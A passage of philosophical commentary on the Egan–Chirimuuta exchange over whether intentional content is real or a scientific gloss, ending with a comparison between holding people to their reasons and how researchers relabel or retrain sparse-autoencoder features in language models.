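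Her target is what Egan calls a "reconstruction of intentionality". (Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way thoughts are about things.) The reconstruction has two stages. First, a computational theory explains the causal processes that direct a creature's activity at relevant parts of its surroundings. This directedness doesn't provide definite contents or conditions for being correct. The gloss then supplies both, and Egan says the two stages together give us full-blooded representation.

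Chirimuuta objects that scientific explanations refer only to causes because that is a precondition of giving them. If they never mention content, this follows from the rules of scientific explanation and isn't a discovery about the world. Similarly, a warehouse inventory that records only weights will contain no prices, but that doesn't show the goods are worthless. She agrees that we can be deflationary about the way scientists talk when they interpret their models, but denies that this gives us any reason to be deflationary about the thoughts and meanings of ordinary life.

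In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan answers that we don't have to choose between the two pictures because her account accommodates both. She rejects only two claims that philosophers have added: that a theory of our cognitive abilities must describe them as representational, and that when we attribute beliefs to each other, we are doing an early form of cognitive science and guessing at sentences in the head. She also doubts that we can always separate causes from reasons in practice. When we say what someone believes, we cite a cause of their behaviour, but we also judge whether the behaviour is rational and encourage them to meet that standard, which makes them easier to predict.

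Chirimuuta attacks the inference that ordinary beliefs are unreal because science omits them, but Egan doesn't make that inference in her reply. Chirimuuta's point that the absence of content from a scientific account proves nothing also doesn't answer Egan's argument from indeterminacy.

Chirimuuta's defence also works better for people than for features. We ask people for their reasons and hold them to what they say, and this practice gives their beliefs a place in the space of reasons whatever neuroscience finds. Users treat chatbots similarly when they ask a model to justify an answer or point out that it has contradicted itself. Friedman and Duede discuss mindshaping, the view that the main purpose of attributing attitudes is to shape behaviour, and allow that this might justify attributing attitudes to language models. But researchers don't ask direction 34M/31164353 to justify firing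 on a passage about Alcatraz; they either change its label or retrain the autoencoder.
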